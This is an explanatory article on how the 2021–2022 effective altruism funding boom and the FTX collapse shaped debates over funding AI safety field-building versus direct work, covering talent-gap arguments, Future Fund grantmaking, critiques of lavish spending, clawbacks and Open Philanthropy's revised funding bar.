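# How the 2021–2022 funding boom and the FTX collapse changed views on AI safety field-building

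## Why AI safety was thought to lack people more than money

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. *Direct work* is the research or policy work itself, such as running experiments on AI models or drafting legislation. *Field-building* increases the number, skill or coordination of the people who do direct work, for example through introductory courses, fellowships, student groups and shared offices. Only a few dozen people worked full time on AI risk in 2017 and more than a thousand did by 2025, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* (2026), which attributes much of the growth to field-building. How much money and effort field-building deserves, compared with direct work, depends partly on what the field is short of, and in the mid-2010s the common view was that it was short of people.

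Much of AI safety's early money and many of its early staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the most effective ways of doing good. Its longtermist members prioritize the far future, which in practice mostly means AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of EA itself. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, Open Philanthropy, began as a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving and reported having directed more than $4 billion to all its causes since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In 2021, the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX acquired a fortune similar in size to Tuna and Moskovitz's.

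EA community building, which enlarges the movement as a whole, overlaps with but differs from AI safety field-building. A general EA student group may send one member into AI research and another into malaria prevention, while a course on AI safety can recruit engineers who have no interest in EA. *Why EA community building* treats the two as separate career choices and argues that the first is still right for many people. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* gives one reason for the overlap, which is that newcomers have to choose between technical research, policy, advocacy and other routes, and choosing well draws on principles central to EA. The estimates of EA's wealth and membership below cover all its causes, not only AI safety.

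### Todd's 2015 argument

Benjamin Todd argued that people in EA should focus more on shortages of talent than of funding in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), published by the EA careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. He thought the emphasis on money was one of the movement's more serious mistakes. EA had grown up around the question of where to donate, and its most distinctive career path was *earning to give*, which means taking a well-paid job to donate much of the salary.

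Todd considered a cause constrained by a type of talent if adding one paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than donating the worker's salary. *Constraints on effective altruism*, a reference page on the EA Forum, gives the example of two organisations that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year but has spent a year failing to find anyone suitable, so it is talent-constrained. The other has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and could not afford several good people who applied, so it is funding-constrained. Todd granted that money can always buy some talent at some price, but in a talent-constrained cause this is slow and expensive. He proposed asking leaders how much money they would trade for a hire. When 80,000 Hours asked four professors of biomedical research a similar question about an especially good researcher, the lowest answer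 was around £100,000 a year and two ran into the millions.

Todd inferred from funders' behaviour that AI safety lacked people more than money. Two university centres, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, had raised large grants but might not be able to fill the posts. Elon Musk had given $10 million for safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and Open Philanthropy had added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining high-quality proposals. Todd also knew of other funders, including billionaires, who wanted to support safety researchers but thought there were too few. These sums were large for a field whose total spending was $1.75 million in 2014 and $3.3 million in 2015, according to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). The largest research group, the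 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had seven research fellows at the end of 2016.

Most of this evidence came from conversations, and some of it points to a different problem. Todd also reported that certain funders held back because they doubted the research could make progress at all and wanted a demonstration that it could. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy announced that AI risk would be a priority for 2016. He saw few grants that were ready to make and described senior staff time as scarcer than money, but he believed some existing organisations had substantial room for more funding. He aimed to increase the number of technically strong people thinking about AI risk, and planned to fund "pipeline building", such as fellowships. His reason, which differed from Todd's, was that a larger field could be valuable later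 even if its first research came to nothing.

Todd expected the imbalance to grow over the following two to five years. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold, since many of them had high earning potential and had just started work. Open Philanthropy, which had potentially $8 billion to donate, was giving tens of millions of dollars a year and planned to reach hundreds of millions. He saw no comparable source of growth in the number of people able to do direct work, who need years of training and then have to earn funders' trust. He was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants rose from about $30 million a year in 2014–2015 to $200–300 million by 2017, as he later recorded in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021).

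He called his reasons for expecting the shortage to outlast those few years more speculative. Any donor can fill a visible funding gap, so such gaps close quickly, whereas a trusted team takes years to build. EA also appealed unusually strongly to people in finance and technology, who would become donors. In a footnote to the 80,000 Hours article, he added that an employer cannot easily tell from day to day whether research on AI risk is going well, and that the questions are too vague to write into a contract. Funders therefore want researchers who share their concern and will choose useful questions without being told. Once all such people have jobs, additional money achieves less because it has to go to people who need expensive oversight or to work that is easier to check.

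### From a shortage of researchers to a case for recruiting

If one more researcher is worth far more to the field than a salary, a programme that produces researchers looks like good value. Todd's advice in 2015 was mostly about individual careers. He recommended less earning to give, more people acquiring the skills for direct work, and better ways of matching people to openings. Field-builders apply the same reasoning to producing researchers. In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal describes a "multiplier" argument that she calls naive: if you spend a little time getting an equally talented friend to do direct work for a whole career, instead of spending that time on direct work yourself, you nearly double your lifetime impact. Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, supports the conclusion but says that it depends on how good your own direct work would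 have been and how easily you can persuade people as talented as yourself.

Todd's definition doesn't settle either point, because it concerns workers who already have the scarce skill, while courses and student groups mostly reach people who don't have it yet. The expected value of teaching a participant is the chance that the programme produces a capable researcher who would not otherwise have become one, multiplied by the value of that researcher. For the programme to be the better use of money, this has to exceed what the same resources, including experienced researchers' teaching time, would achieve in direct work. A severe shortage raises the value of each success, but it also raises the value of the work that mentors give up to teach, because they are the people in short supply. A funder might do better to attract established machine-learning researchers from other topics, or to hire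 managers who free researchers' time. Both are also field-building, so the shortage alone doesn't show that a funder should start with beginners.

By 2020 Todd held something close to this view. In *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (Koehler, Todd and colleagues, 2020), he said that EA had first lacked money, then generally able people, and now lacked specific skills and the capacity to vet, train and manage newcomers. He said graduates without special training perhaps found it a little harder to get a job than in 2016, and that EA had no equivalent of Teach For America, which places large numbers of new graduates in schools. He cited Open Philanthropy's 2018 recruitment of research analysts, in which more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed aligned with its mission. Open Philanthropy gave about twelve of them trials and hired five,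 though it had money for more. Todd inferred that it still lacked people who could start useful research at once, and perhaps the managers to train the others.

There is still a case for training beginners, since every experienced researcher was once one. Richard Ngo observed in *The career and the community* (2019) that if a field will lack some kind of person in fifteen years, it already lacks a way to produce them. That supports starting the training early, if the field has fifteen years to benefit from it. Ngo, who worked in AI safety, still wanted most new graduates to spend their first years building experience elsewhere. He guessed, calling himself very uninformed, that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer. Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, said in *Potential risks from advanced AI* (2017) that growing the field was not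 certain to be the correct strategy, but that it at least gave the organization something to measure.

### Objections and the 2018 correction

According to *Constraints on effective altruism*, Vipul Naik suggested in 2014, before Todd's article, that organisations might be causing their own talent constraints by paying too little, although other considerations weigh against this. Todd's organisation, 80,000 Hours, answered in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (2018) with an example in which ten staff earn $100,000 each and the employer offers 10% more to attract an eleventh. Fairness requires the same rise for everyone, so the new hire costs $110,000 plus another $100,000 in rises, about double the old salary. In the 2020 interview, Koehler and colleagues also discussed fixed university pay scales and Todd's impression that the people who care most about doing good tend to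 care least about money. These points explain why raising pay works poorly as a quick remedy, but they don't show that pay was already high enough. The example also partly supports Naik's suggestion, because an employer that cannot afford the doubled cost is short of money as well as people.

Another objection was that the shortages differed by cause. In *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap*, Kat Woods (2018) estimated that AI needed about 50 more people and little money, while global poverty work needed about ten more people and $86 million. She was not very confident in these numbers, particularly the one for AI. One commenter pointed out that 50 would be a large gap if the whole AI safety community had only about 50 members. Another said that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which worked on AI among other risks, was short of funds. Todd had already made an exception for the campaign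 against factory farming in 2015, so Woods was correcting the slogan more than his article. They agreed that AI lacked people more than money.

Some job seekers felt misled by talk of a talent shortage. Ngo wrote that "talent-constrained" had turned out to be a very misleading phrase, because talented people, especially recent graduates, could not find jobs at EA organisations and became disillusioned with the movement. He had expected entry into AI safety to be easy, an impression he attributed mainly to the students around him. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours research* describes a job seeker who had heard of "talent gaps" and assumed that any generally capable person could get a job at an EA organisation fairly easily.

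In November 2018, 80,000 Hours accepted part of the blame and said that causes usually lack specific skills rather than "talent" in general. Work on AI needed machine-learning researchers who understood the alignment problem and could define new lines of research, people able to run small nonprofits or academic institutes, researchers who could clarify ill-defined questions of strategy, and people with the standing to take influential government posts. Narrow requirements make hiring harder, so a "talent gap" may be evidence that most people *cannot* easily help. If ordinary employers accept 1–10% of applicants, one that accepts three times that share still rejects at least 70%. An organisation may also lack both money and skills, or lack neither and be limited by its management.

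The correction changed what the 2015 claim meant in practice. If the field lacks people who can lead a new research programme, funders have reason to look for such people and to support the few who might become leaders, but much less reason to maximise attendance at an introductory course. Ngo thought even "skills" was too narrow, since networks and credentials often matter as much, and he worried that readers would misread the new phrase as they had the old one. The grievance persisted in a more recent forum thread, *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, where a job seeker asks why organisations with money and hundreds of well-qualified applicants do not hire more of them and, if management capacity limits hiring, why nobody spends the money on managers and training.

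### The 2021 estimate

In late 2020 Todd thought that the number of skilled people had partly caught up with the money. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply. In July 2021 80,000 Hours published his estimate that donors had committed about $46 billion to EA causes, though he said this could easily be off by $10 billion. Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy accounted for $22.5 billion and the FTX team for $16.5 billion. He put the 2015 total at roughly $10 billion, which implied growth of about 37% a year. The number of active members, about 7,400, had grown by 10–20% a year since 2018. Donors were giving about $420 million a year, around 1% of the committed capital.

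Much of that capital was in unsold shares and crypto assets. The FTX figure relied on a private funding round that valued the company at $18 billion. Todd noted that the founders held most of the equity and would probably crash the price if they tried to sell a large fraction. He also warned that FTX's value "could easily fall 80%" in a market crash, or if a competitor displaced it. Such a fall in the FTX team's wealth would have removed about $13 billion from his total. The founders had so far given only millions of dollars a year and had no foundation. Their main grantmaker for longtermist causes, the FTX Future Fund, opened in February 2022.

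Todd used the term *funding overhang* for money beyond what the available people and projects can use well, and he illustrated its growth with what he called "semi-made-up numbers". Suppose that EA donors employ 30% of the movement's members at $100,000 each, and that a fund can pay out 2% of its value every year without shrinking in real terms. The overhang is the yearly payout minus the yearly payroll:

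overhang = (2% × capital) − (30% × members × $100,000)

| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| Members | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly payout at 2% | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Members employed (30%) | 750 | 2,250 |
| Yearly payroll | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang per year | $125 million | $775 million |

In this example, capital grows fivefold and membership threefold, so payroll falls from 37.5% of the payout to 22.5%. Even if capital had only tripled, to $30 billion, the overhang would have grown in dollars, to $375 million. Todd thought the 2% payout might be very conservative. Donors who meant to spend everything within thirty years could withdraw 3–4% a year.

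Other assumptions push the answer upwards. The model counts only salaries as costs, so it leaves out computing, offices and grants to researchers outside EA. It also combines all causes, although Todd believed that the overhang was in longtermist work and in building EA itself, and was less sure that global health had one. The most awkward assumption for field-building is that every member counts the same. A new recruit reduces the overhang by drawing a salary, whatever the work is worth. This returns to the general idea of "talent" that 80,000 Hours had abandoned in 2018.

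Todd's career advice distinguished between roles more than his model did. He most wanted researchers who could conceive large projects, managers who could run them and grantmakers who could judge them. A new donor would typically have to give over $3 million a year, and often over $10 million, to match one well-suited person in such a role. Junior and supporting staff were valuable too, but the number of jobs for them depended on how many leaders there were to create those jobs. He counted about 40 supporting roles advertised in two months across 80,000 Hours' top problem areas, or perhaps 240 a year, and guessed that around 1,000 early-career members wanted jobs of that kind. By those figures, there were about four such people for every opening when the overhang was at its largest.

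## The case for rapid growth in 2022 and the objections made at the time

The FTX fortune grew again within a year of Todd's estimate. In May 2022 the philosopher Will MacAskill, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, put the wealth of FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, at $24 billion in *Effective altruism and the current funding situation*. Bankman-Fried intended to give away essentially all of it. MacAskill thought EA could fail by wasting the money or damaging its own culture, or by being too timid to use the money. He thought being too timid was the less noticeable failure and probably the more likely one.

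### MacAskill's argument for spending faster

Part of his reasoning was that people criticise organisations that perform badly but rarely criticise anyone for failing to found one that ought to exist. Nonprofit founders also lack the prospect of wealth that persuades entrepreneurs to take risks. Both facts encourage caution even where boldness would do more good.

Bankman-Fried and his FTX colleague Gary Wang had about $30 billion between them, which at a 5% real return would yield $1.5 billion a year. MacAskill supposed that the FTX Future Fund would give away $300 million in 2022, $1.2 billion less than that return. Few existing groups in AI risk or community building could use such sums productively, so people would have to start new ones. MacAskill said he was more sympathetic than most people in EA to saving money for later, but he still wanted giving to rise greatly. Organisations able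 to use the money would take time to build, and EA could later decide not to fund them.

He also thought outreach had paid for itself many times over. He estimated that EA had spent about $200 million and attracted more than $30 billion in potential donations, a ratio of 150 to 1. He then considered an introductory retreat costing $200 per person. The expected donations would exceed the cost if the retreat gave an attendee more than a 1 in 500,000 chance of going on to donate $100 million, and he believed the real chance was orders of magnitude higher.

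His argument for experiments was similar. Suppose a funder makes 100 grants of $100,000 each. Ninety-nine achieve nothing, but one reveals a project that can absorb $100 million and produce 20% more value per dollar than the funder's marginal spending. The extra value is $20 million, twice the cost of all the grants. The argument holds if the funder can recognise the success and is willing to stop funding the other 99.

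The outreach argument is weaker. Bankman-Fried's and Wang's fortunes alone were about as large as the $30 billion, so the ratio came mostly from one company, and MacAskill noted that FTX might crash. He thought the ratio would still be well above 10 to 1 for anyone who doubted that EA could repeat such a success. But he measured the benefit in donations, and another billionaire would have done little to supply the research leaders that the field lacked. If an additional researcher is worth, say, $1 million to the field, the retreat breaks even if it has a 1 in 5,000 chance of producing one, which is still a low bar but a hundred times higher than MacAskill's.

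MacAskill conceded that lavish spending could repel morally serious people, that applicants might come to believe whatever attracted grants, and that easy money might keep mediocre projects going. He thought most of the spending that had worried people came from "unforced errors" that EA could avoid without scaling back its plans. He wrote in a personal capacity, but he was one of the Future Fund's four team members and was helping to carry out the strategy he defended.

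### How the Future Fund made grants

At its launch, the Future Fund planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and thought it could manage up to $1 billion. Its team wanted to test ways of giving away very large sums. One was regranting, which gave trusted individuals budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars from which to recommend grants. Staff checked each recommendation for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and typically decided within 72 hours, according to the *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022). The Fund paid regrantors based on the volume and quality of their grants, and partly on whether it later funded the projects they had started.

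The other main test was an open call, which gave anyone three weeks to propose a project. Staff also found and funded projects themselves, much as other foundations do. By the end of June the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

| Method | Grants and investments | Total (rounded) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
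| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

The team liked regranting best. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and most of the regrants went to opportunities that staff would not otherwise have known about. More than 100 people had regranting budgets, though over half had not yet made a grant. Even so, the Fund gave out more than half of its money through staff-led grantmaking, the least novel of the three methods, in 25 grants.

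The open call drew over 1,700 applications, and the Fund accepted 4% of them. The team had hoped that technology founders outside EA would launch projects once somebody explained what was needed and made the money easy to get. Few did, and most of the applications that interested the team came from people already working in the Fund's areas or involved in EA. A commenter on the update doubted that three weeks was long enough for an outsider with a full-time job to prepare a fundable idea. The call was therefore a weak test of that hope, but the result is what one would expect if the field lacked people who could lead projects more than it lacked money.

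The Fund made 76 AI grants worth $20 million and 61 effective altruism grants worth $34 million. Neither dollar total measures spending on AI safety field-building. The AI grants also paid for direct work, such as $1.5 million for a Cornell mathematician and his collaborators to study alignment theory. One of the largest effective altruism grants, about $14 million, went to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups for the movement as a whole.

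### What the money bought

The clearest case of AI safety field-building was the ML Safety Scholars Program, a summer course in machine learning and its safety problems, mostly for undergraduates. A regrant provided up to $490,000 for up to 100 students. Thomas Woodside, who managed the course, reported in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that more than 450 people applied and just over 100 were admitted. Of these, 63 graduated and 41 dropped out, many of them because the work took more time than they expected. If the organisers spent the whole grant, each graduate cost about $7,800.

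Completing the course did not make someone a researcher, and anyone could study the lectures alone for free online. Most graduates said they would not have taken the course without the stipend of up to $4,500, and 44 of the 63 said the course had made them think AI safety was a more important problem. Woodside noted that the survey left out those who had quit. At the same illustrative value of $1 million per additional researcher, the grant would repay its cost if every two courses of this size produced one additional researcher. That seems achievable, but Woodside had not yet surveyed graduates about what they did next. The calculation also omits the time of the teaching assistants, some of whom might otherwise have spent the summer on research.

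The Atlas Fellowship was much further from AI research. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) announced $50,000 scholarships and a free summer programme for about 100 students. In the full announcement, its founders argued that many of the world's problems lacked talented people while much of the world's talent was in high school, competing for places at Harvard. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy gave $5 million each, according to the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page. Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, an entry in a charity database, lists 106 students in five eleven-day programmes in 2022. Full scholarships for all of them would have cost $5.3 million. The second year's announcement cut the scholarship to $10,000. High schoolers were years away from research or policy jobs, and many would choose other careers, so Atlas had to find a few exceptional people to justify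 its cost as AI safety field-building.

The Future Fund also made more than 30 grants for training and career changes, ranging from $1,450 to $175,000. Some paid for direct work immediately. Andi Peng, for example, received $42,600 for salary and computing to do alignment research. In another case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on biological weapons and offered him funding to work on biosecurity full time. The Fund approved the grant within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. Speed was clearly useful here because the regrantor already knew the student's work and the job he would otherwise take.

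Open Philanthropy was also expanding. Its team for longtermist community building, which funded student groups and fellowships among other things, gave about $60 million in 2021 and was hiring four more people in early 2022. Open Philanthropy funded research as well as recruitment. *EA Organization Updates April May 2022* lists its Atlas grant beside $13.3 million for research at MIT on trends in AI and computing.

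### The objections of spring 2022

MacAskill was partly answering complaints posted on the EA Forum in the preceding weeks. George Rosenfeld (2022), in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics*, thought the spending was probably very good overall, but he now had to defend it more often than EA's ideas. Student groups were paying for weekly restaurant dinners and weekend retreats, and even some committed members found this wasteful. Everyone in the exchange argued from personal experience. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, replied that EA's earlier reluctance to pay for such things had made him doubt its seriousness, since their benefits seemed to far outweigh their costs. Todd agreed that frugality could be counterproductive, for example when a group lost sign-ups at a student fair to save money on a larger table. He accepted, though, that frugality had been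 a hard-to-fake sign of altruism and that EA now needed another.

Rosenfeld also worried that money would distort people's judgement. A first-year student who starts a longtermist group can expect pay and free flights to conferences, and so has less reason to question longtermism. He had met several organisers who were unconvinced by longtermism but pursued it for the money. Longtermist work gives little feedback on whether it is succeeding, so a mistake that benefits everyone financially could last for years. MacAskill's partial remedy was to spread decisions among many funders, and he cited regranting as an example. Regranting gave people with unusual ideas more places to apply, but the regrantors still depended on the one fund that had chosen them.

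Others feared that applicants would deceive funders. In *The Vultures Are Circling* (2022), the pseudonymous CitizenTen described people boasting online that they could get a grant just by pretending to care about a cause. CitizenTen admitted that the evidence was hearsay and that this was not yet a problem, and opposed both stricter funding and EA loyalty tests. Figures from ML Safety Scholars give some idea of the scale. Woodside suspected 19 students of plagiarism, nearly a fifth of those admitted, and thought that at least two had enrolled only for the stipend. The organisers expelled those two and paid them nothing. Requiring finished work protected most of the money, a safeguard that an unconditional scholarship lacks.

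*The funding conversation we left unfinished* (2025) lists posts from spring 2022, including one in which Ben Kuhn considered grift a bigger risk than bad appearances or motivated thinking. If dishonest applicants only took half the money, the rest could still do half the good. The greater danger is that people who want money or influence for themselves benefit from hiding poor results and promoting others who will not expose them. Funders then lose the information they need to tell good projects from bad, and honest colleagues leave. Larger and faster programmes are more exposed, since a funder who knows every grantee personally is harder to mislead. Nobody had measured how far this had gone in 2022.

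In *Bad Omens in Current Community Building* (2022), Theo Hawking argued that student groups were driving away independent thinkers by trying to maximise the number of "highly engaged" members. A newcomer who disputes the opening arguments takes up an organiser's time and may never join, while one who is looking for direction joins quickly and sincerely, and counts as a success. Some organisers read from scripts and logged private conversations in a database without asking. EA's leaders said they most needed policy experts, managers, founders and people who could set priorities, but Hawking thought these people were especially likely to resist a sales pitch.

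Hawking also pointed out that if a movement doubles every year, half of its members have been in it for less than a year. EA as a whole was growing far more slowly. Todd had estimated 10–20% a year, at which rate newcomers would make up 9–17% of members if nobody left. The worry applies better to student groups, where members leave at graduation and some organisers had heard of EA only months earlier.

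Hawking's evidence was a handful of friends and some conversations with organisers. A commenter objected that one could as easily invent a sceptic whom EA attracts and a follower whom it loses. Hawking granted that counting committed people made most sense in AI safety, because one person working on the problem is worth more than many who merely find it important. A Cambridge organiser who shared the concerns had come to prefer groups devoted to a particular problem, which ask for less commitment and do not require anyone to adopt an identity. On that view, the objection applies more to general EA recruitment than to a technical course on AI safety.

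### Moving effort to direct work

Unlike these critics, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2022) asked directly, in *Longtermist EA needs more Phase 2 work*, whether field-building was taking too large a share of people's effort. He called acquiring resources and working out what to do Phase 1, and using those resources to change the world Phase 2. He counted work as Phase 2 when its effects would still be good if the whole community disappeared. He guessed that less than 10% of longtermist effort met this standard and thought this too little, although he believed Phase 1 deserved to be a major focus. He argued that Phase 2 work shows people sooner whether their plans succeed and attracts recruits who want to see results, and that some opportunities may be gone by the time the movement is larger.

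He put almost all alignment research in Phase 1 because its main product was guidance for future researchers, so his division differs from the one between field-building and direct work. A funder could therefore move money from student groups to research without addressing his complaint. Aaron Scher, a student group organiser, replied that the argument was hard to apply to AI because he knew of no Phase 2 project there that looked better than adding skilled people and ideas. He also feared that acting early would do harm. Another commenter suggested that EA could pay experts to advise lawyers arguing for transparency in cases British courts were hearing about the secrecy of government AI systems. Nobody estimated what that would achieve, but it answers Scher's request for a concrete alternative better than a general call for action.

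Cotton-Barratt's estimate depends on who is counted. In *Who's the "we" in "we are not doing phase 2 work"?* the head of Wave, a company of more than 2,000 people founded on EA principles, objected that organisations with an EA label naturally lean towards preparation, while people influenced by EA do much of their practical work elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt answered that he had meant only longtermist EA, which did not include Wave. The Future Fund's team shared some of Cotton-Barratt's concern. After reading its open-call applications, it said it would like to see people in EA propose work that was "less meta and more object-level".

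### Whether the objections depended on FTX

All of these arguments predate the collapse, and none depends on FTX having committed fraud. Free dinners give the same impression whoever pays for them, and Open Philanthropy had put as much into Atlas as the Future Fund had. Distorted judgement and grift require only generous funding and weak checks. Hawking's selection effect could arise in a movement with little money if it counted its converts, and Cotton-Barratt's complaint was about people's time as well as money. The 2025 post that lists the spring debate revives it for donations expected from employees of the AI company Anthropic, and *Are we now in the vulture-feeding business?* does the same for new AI wealth in general.

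MacAskill's case depended on FTX more than his critics' did, since the company supplied both his best example of successful outreach and much of the money he wanted to spend. He and his critics argued about how to use that money. A commenter on the 2025 post observed that his essay did not address whether the donors had obtained it honestly.

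## How the FTX collapse cut funding and raised the standard for growth

FTX went bankrupt on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team had resigned the day before (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, an open letter by Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, said that they could no longer process grants and that the Fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. MacAskill, who had argued six months earlier that EA was more likely to spend too timidly than too freely, also signed the letter.

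Organisations that had already received FTX money could also lose it. A bankrupt company's estate can try to recover gifts the company made before it failed, so that creditors get more. FTX's lawyers listed more than 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the bankruptcy examiner's *FTX Examiner Report*. Effective Ventures, the pair of charities that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours, paid back $26,786,503, which was everything it had received from FTX in 2022, according to its *EV updates*. BERI, a nonprofit that supports research on existential risk, also returned all its FTX funds. A group that had spent a grant in the summer of 2022 might have had to find the same sum again a year or two later.

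### Open Philanthropy's new bar

Open Philanthropy was now by far the largest remaining funder. In November 2022 it paused most new commitments in AI risk, biosecurity and EA community growth, though it still made some urgent grants that seemed clearly strong. The pause lasted until about the end of the year (Karnofsky 2023, *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”*).

The loss of FTX left more projects competing for Open Philanthropy's money, but Karnofsky also gave other reasons for it to become more selective. Markets had fallen, particularly the shares of Meta, Facebook's parent company. The longtermist community and Open Philanthropy's spending were also growing, so Open Philanthropy would have had some reason to be more selective even if FTX had survived. Todd had warned in 2021 that EA's wealth was heavily concentrated in Facebook and FTX, and both lost value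 in the same year. Nobody outside Open Philanthropy knew exactly how much it had lost. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) recorded Moskovitz's comment that Bloomberg's estimate of his wealth was close, apart from about $3 billion in foundations, while Forbes's estimate was about half of Bloomberg's.

Karnofsky's team then had to choose a new *funding bar*, the lowest expected value at which a funder will make a grant. Staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and some made by FTX-associated funders. They ranked one grant above another if they would choose it when they could make only one of the two. Sometimes they ranked the first million dollars of a grant above the next million, because extra money for the same project tends to achieve less. They divided the list into tiers, with tier 1 the best.

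They also worked out how much they could spend each year before their longtermist capital ran out. If investments return 5% a year after inflation, spending 8% of the initial capital every year uses it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% uses it up in about 50. They compared these amounts with the cost of funding everything down to each tier. With what Karnofsky called a heavy dose of intuition, they decided to fund tier 4 and above, and to fund tier 5 under certain conditions, such as when a grant took little time to investigate.

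About 40% of Open Philanthropy's recent longtermist grant money had gone to grants in tier 4 or better, and about 70% to tier 5 or better. Karnofsky estimated that roughly 55% would have passed the new bar, but he did not consider the rest bad grants. He expected total longtermist funding to stay flat or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder. Under the new policy, spending could also double before it reached the 20-year pace. By his figures, Open Philanthropy was starting by spending around 4% of its capital a year, less than its assumed return, and saving money for the better opportunities it expected to find later.

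Staff merged the grant rankings from AI, biosecurity and community growth into one list, and Open Philanthropy published only the totals. The exercise therefore shows how scarce money had become relative to projects, but not whether field-building had become a worse use of money than research. Karnofsky agreed that estimating each grant's value per dollar would be better in principle, but previous attempts had not produced numbers he trusted enough to act on. A commenter asked him to publish the full list so founders could see what Open Philanthropy would support and other funders could fill the gaps. Others feared that readers would treat a grant's tier as a judgment of the whole organisation. Jonas Vollmer, a co-founder of the Atlas Fellowship, first offered to let people see Atlas's tier even if it was poor, then withdrew the offer because he expected them to misinterpret it.

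### The squeeze on smaller funders

The Long-Term Future Fund, which mostly makes small grants to individuals and new projects, had more applicants and less money. It received an average of 35 applications a month in late 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in early 2023 (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations*). FTX collapsed in November 2022, so the collapse can explain little of the increase from 2021 to 2022. At the end of 2022 the fund raised its bar to a level that 28% of its earlier grants that year would have missed. By July 2023 it had less than $1 million in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold about the weakest 40% of the grants that passed the higher bar. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 45% of the fund's money in 2022, so people who applied to both were partly asking the same donor twice.

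The shortage also affected research. When Bergal and colleagues wrote, the fund had approved $220,000 for a year's work by Alexander Turner, an alignment researcher, but had not yet paid it. Three engineers who had received a $200,000 grant to build a prediction market were doing at least as well as Linchuan Zhang, one of the fund's managers, had expected, but he thought a grant of that size was arguably much more costly to make than it had been a year earlier. His colleague Oliver Habryka wondered whether to cut stipends, which he had been setting at about 30% below industry pay. Cutting them would make the fund's money last longer, but the field would lose some of the people it had been trying to attract.

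The fullest figures come from the Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which studied funding for "meta" work. Such work helps EA do more good indirectly, for example by recruiting people, raising donations or comparing causes. According to CEARCH's *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report* (Tan, 2024), meta funding excluding FTX rose from $109 million in 2021 to $193 million in 2022, then fell to $117 million in 2023. Open Philanthropy provided $299 million of the $419 million three-year total and accounted for most of the rise and fall. Its grants for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks tripled in 2022, then fell in 2023 to twice their 2021 level.

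By these figures, the contraction mostly reversed the growth of one exceptional year. CEARCH left FTX out because clawbacks had made its grants work more like loans, which makes the boom look smaller than it felt at the time. If all $34 million the Future Fund had given to effective altruism by June 2022 counted as meta work, the fall in 2023 would be 48% instead of 39%. Yearly totals are also uneven because Open Philanthropy sometimes records a three- or five-year commitment entirely in its first year. Still, the reduction seems to have lasted. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) calculated that meta grants in 2024 were 21% below their 2022 level, and longtermist grants 13% below.

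Meta work is broader than AI safety field-building. The closest match in CEARCH's data is longtermist spending on talent and on a mixed category that includes community groups, events and shared offices. Together these received $259 million over the three years, though some of that went to biosecurity and other risks. An employee of EA Funds, which runs the Long-Term Future Fund, disputed much of what CEARCH had written about EA Funds. The employee agreed that community builders now found it harder to raise money than in 2022, and called 2022 an "era of unjustly excessive spending" in a comment on the *EA Meta Funding Landscape Report*.

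### Two programmes that closed

AI Safety Support helped people enter the field, particularly those without contacts in it. It offered career conversations, a newsletter, health coaching and an online discussion group. By July 2022 it had received $200,000 each from the Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and $25,000 from EA Funds, but it shut down in July 2023, according to the EA Forum's *AI Safety Support (Organisation)*. Its head called this an indefinite pause and said lack of money was one reason, though not the only one. When asked for more detail, he confirmed that he was also burnt out. The charity behind it continued to support several other projects.

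The organisation had run out of money while waiting for the Long-Term Future Fund to decide on its application. Its head learned only after announcing the pause that the fund had delayed because it was short of money, and that it would already have rejected the application if it had fallen below the fund's usual bar. Another donor who could have paid for a year's work had hesitated, assuming that the fund had plenty of money and was holding back because of some concern about the organisation. Donors who rely on one another's judgement can turn a temporary shortage into a closure. The case is weak evidence about whether the services were worth their cost, because no funder had concluded that they weren't.

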